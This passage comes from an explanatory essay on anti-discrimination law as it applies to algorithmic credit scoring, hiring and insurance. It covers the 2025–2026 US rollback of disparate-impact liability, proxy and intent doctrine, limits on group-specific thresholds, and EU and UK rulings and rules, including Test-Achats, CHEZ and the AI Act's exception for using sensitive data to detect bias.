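In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which calls for eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department removed such liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

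In August, the Federal Trade Commission also abandoned disparate impact cases, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The biggest change for lenders came on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, issued a rule stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, but the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.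 The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the case for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second such suit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

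In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had interpreted the law unconstitutionally by making employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent. The office argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers protect themselves from liability by making decisions based on race. In its view, disparate impact should be used only to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

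The office would also make practices much easier to justify, because an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related unless the worker showed otherwise. An employer could then defend a weak predictor almost as easily as a strong one. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court struck down the use of a general intelligence test because the company had not shown that the test predicted performance.

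The opinion doesn't bind the courts. Crowell advises employers that they can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and state-law claims remain available. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgage lending. But private plaintiffs seldom have a regulator's access to a company's models and data, so they may find it harder to prove that a particular score caused a disparity.

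The Uniform Guidelines may soon be withdrawn too. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them.

### When a neutral criterion counts as intentional

Even after the retreat, companies may not choose a proxy in order to select people by group. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a lender that deliberately adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy still commits disparate treatment under the CFPB's new rule.

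Attorney General Pam Bondi took the same approach in a memorandum of 29 July 2025. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the memorandum treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation adopts them to favour or disfavour people because of a protected characteristic. It is addressed to federal agencies, but Foley's *Attorney General Memo to Federal Agencies Provides Further Insight* points out that it applies equally to anyone who receives federal money, including universities, hospitals and local governments. The memorandum's recommended practices are not binding.

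The memorandum mainly concerns programmes meant to help disadvantaged groups. It treats a university that recruits in certain neighbourhoods in order to admit more Black students the same way as a bank that avoids those neighbourhoods in order to refuse Black customers. In the dispute over whether a proxy depends on statistics, history or intention, the Justice Department has therefore chosen intention.

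Todd Blanche had replaced Bondi as acting Attorney General by June 2026, but the department kept this view. Its Office of Legal Counsel wrote that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Courts have not always agreed. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school board's new admissions criteria for a selective high school. The board had changed the criteria partly to make the school more diverse, but officials could not see applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, and the office cites Justice Alito's dissent from that refusal as one of the authorities for its position.

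A test based on intent works poorly for machine learning, because a model can learn a proxy that nobody was looking for. The lender in Scenario I has broken the law if it deletes the group but keeps language because language reveals the group, but intent would be difficult to prove if the lender never checked what language reveals. Showing that the lender discovered the effect later may not prove intent either. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a government intends to discriminate only if it acts because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

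Some states go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class.

### Are group-specific thresholds legal?

In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't correct a hiring test by the method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a threshold for each group.

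ECOA contains no such sentence, but the result is probably the same. The corrected score in Scenario II treats equally wealthy applicants differently because of their groups, which is disparate treatment on an ordinary reading of the law. Lenders could once offer some group-based help through special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who might otherwise be denied credit. According to the CFPB's Regulation B page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who is eligible. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports the bureau's reasoning that a programme reserved for a protected group "inherently discriminates against ineligible individuals". The plaintiffs challenging the rule call such programmes an important way to overcome past and present discrimination in lending.

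The law is less clear about a correction that uses the attribute during training but not for new applicants. The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim. But the court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity.

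An employer that chooses between two equally accurate blind models before using either one can argue that it is designing a fair test, because it has no results to throw out and no candidate has already earned a promotion. The Office of Legal Counsel would presumably answer that choosing a model to change its racial results is also intentional discrimination. An employer might therefore face a private claim for ignoring the less harmful model and a government claim for choosing it. Voluntary affirmative action offers employers less legal protection than it did, because the EEOC withdrew its decades-old guidance on such plans in June 2026, as Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reported.

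Many lenders can't measure their error rates by group because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask for an applicant's race or sex. It makes exceptions for mortgages, where lenders must ask, and for lenders testing their own compliance. Federal law also requires data on applicants for small-business loans, but in May 2026 the CFPB simplified the race and ethnicity categories and stopped requiring data on prices and reasons for refusal. These changes will make it harder for outsiders to see whether similar businesses get similar terms.

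### Europe and the Test-Achats ruling

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend such a criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only specific exceptions written into the law.

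One of those exceptions was in a 2004 directive that banned insurers from charging men and women different prices. The exception let countries permit differences where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged it, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. Since then, insurers have not been allowed to charge new customers different prices because of their sex.

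Without rejecting the statistics, the court reasoned that the directive treats men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exception with no time limit would defeat its aim of equal treatment. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the court, had argued more broadly that insurers use sex as a convenient substitute for habits and conditions that are harder to measure, and that convenience does not excuse this. Phelps described the same cost-saving behaviour in employers.

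Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, insurers may still use a feature correlated with sex if it is a genuine risk factor in its own right. The guidelines give engine size as an example, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. City residence in the earlier insurance example would qualify, because it raised the risk by 0.05 on its own. The guidelines don't settle whether an insurer may also charge for the 0.06 it added as a proxy for the group.

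EU law also leaves some groups without protection in insurance and lending. It bans discrimination by sex and ethnic origin in goods and services, but bans discrimination by age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment. Insurers can therefore charge young drivers more unless national law forbids it.

National law sometimes prohibits scoring people by protected attributes. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal considered the case of a man who had been refused credit for an online purchase. The credit company had no record of him having payment problems. It had scored him using statistics about his age, sex, first language and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ruled this discriminatory and threatened the company with a fine of €100,000 if it continued.

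EU law can also treat a practice aimed at a neighbourhood as ethnic discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, to stop tampering, and less than two metres up elsewhere. In *CHEZ* (2015) the Court of Justice said this was direct discrimination if the company had chosen the practice because of the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise it would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it.

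Accuracy can show that a neutral criterion is appropriate, but not that it is necessary. The lender in Scenario I would struggle to show that relying on language was necessary if it could easily have obtained a second financial record.

Group-specific thresholds face legal obstacles in Europe too. EU law permits positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited it in cases about public jobs. The court has allowed employers to prefer women over equally qualified men, provided that they consider each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured candidates of the underrepresented sex even when they were less qualified. A lender does something similar if it automatically accepts applicants with a lower chance of repaying because of their group. The EU's directive on ethnic origin allows countries to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage,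 so a lender would have a stronger legal case if a national law authorised its thresholds.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

In Europe, the GDPR generally forbids companies to process data on race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another special justification. Data on sex and age fall under the ordinary rules for personal data. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that this restriction covers an agency that only calculates credit scores if lenders rely heavily on those scores.

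Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must then restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

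The exception helps providers measure unequal error rates more than it helps correct them. A provider can use ethnicity to check whether its error rates differ between ethnic groups, and to reweight its training data as Amsterdam did with nationality. But discrimination law still applies, so the exception does not allow a provider to set a different threshold for each ethnic group.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to companies that use AI systems as well as those that provide them, and to systems that are not high-risk. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also revised the Act's timetable. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the application dates changed in 2026 and that the duty of banks, insurers and others to assess their systems' effects on fundamental rights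 now begins on 2 December 2027.

The AI Act doesn't make equalized odds a test either. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and, where appropriate, describe how well a system performs for particular groups. This could reveal unequal error rates, but the Act sets no limit on them. In May 2026, the Commission's research department published a method for assessing risks to fundamental rights that doesn't use numerical scores. As Rijo describes it, the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, and doesn't average the ratings. The method is advice for applicants for research funding, not official guidance on the Act.

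The Act does ban one use of profiling. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The ban applies however accurate the profiling is, and it uses the GDPR's broad definition of profiling. Systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime remain legal. Amnesty wants a much broader ban that would also cover migration and social security.

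### Britain and proxy data

In 2004 Britain's House of Lords ruled that immigration officers at Prague airport had directly discriminated by race when they questioned Roma travellers more suspiciously than others. The officers did this because Roma were more likely to be planning to claim asylum, and the judges held that it was discrimination even if that generalization was true. Lady Hale explained that the law requires officials to treat each person as an individual and not to assume that they are like other members of their group.

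Britain also has a precedent for a perfect proxy. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council's rule did not mention sex and its motive was to help people on low incomes. By the same reasoning, a lender that used language in place of group membership could be guilty of direct discrimination, even unintentionally, if the language matched the group exactly. If the match were less exact, the claim would normally be for indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

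The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, has been examining proxies of this looser kind in job advertising. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, an event announcement from September 2026, outlines the commission's work with LinkedIn on the tools employers use to choose who sees their advertisements. Employers might select people by current employer, education or membership of an online group. These choices can unintentionally steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The commission has made recommendations to advertising platforms and raised questions about transparency, ways to report problems and fairness testing.

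Someone who never sees a job advertisement doesn't appear in any record of applications, so an audit of the employer's error rates would miss the disadvantage of not seeing it. That person also has little reason to suspect the disadvantage and complain.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the existing law "patchy and confused". It gives the profiling of prisoners as one example of harm, because it disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also thinks developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations may be unable to check what a score relies on.
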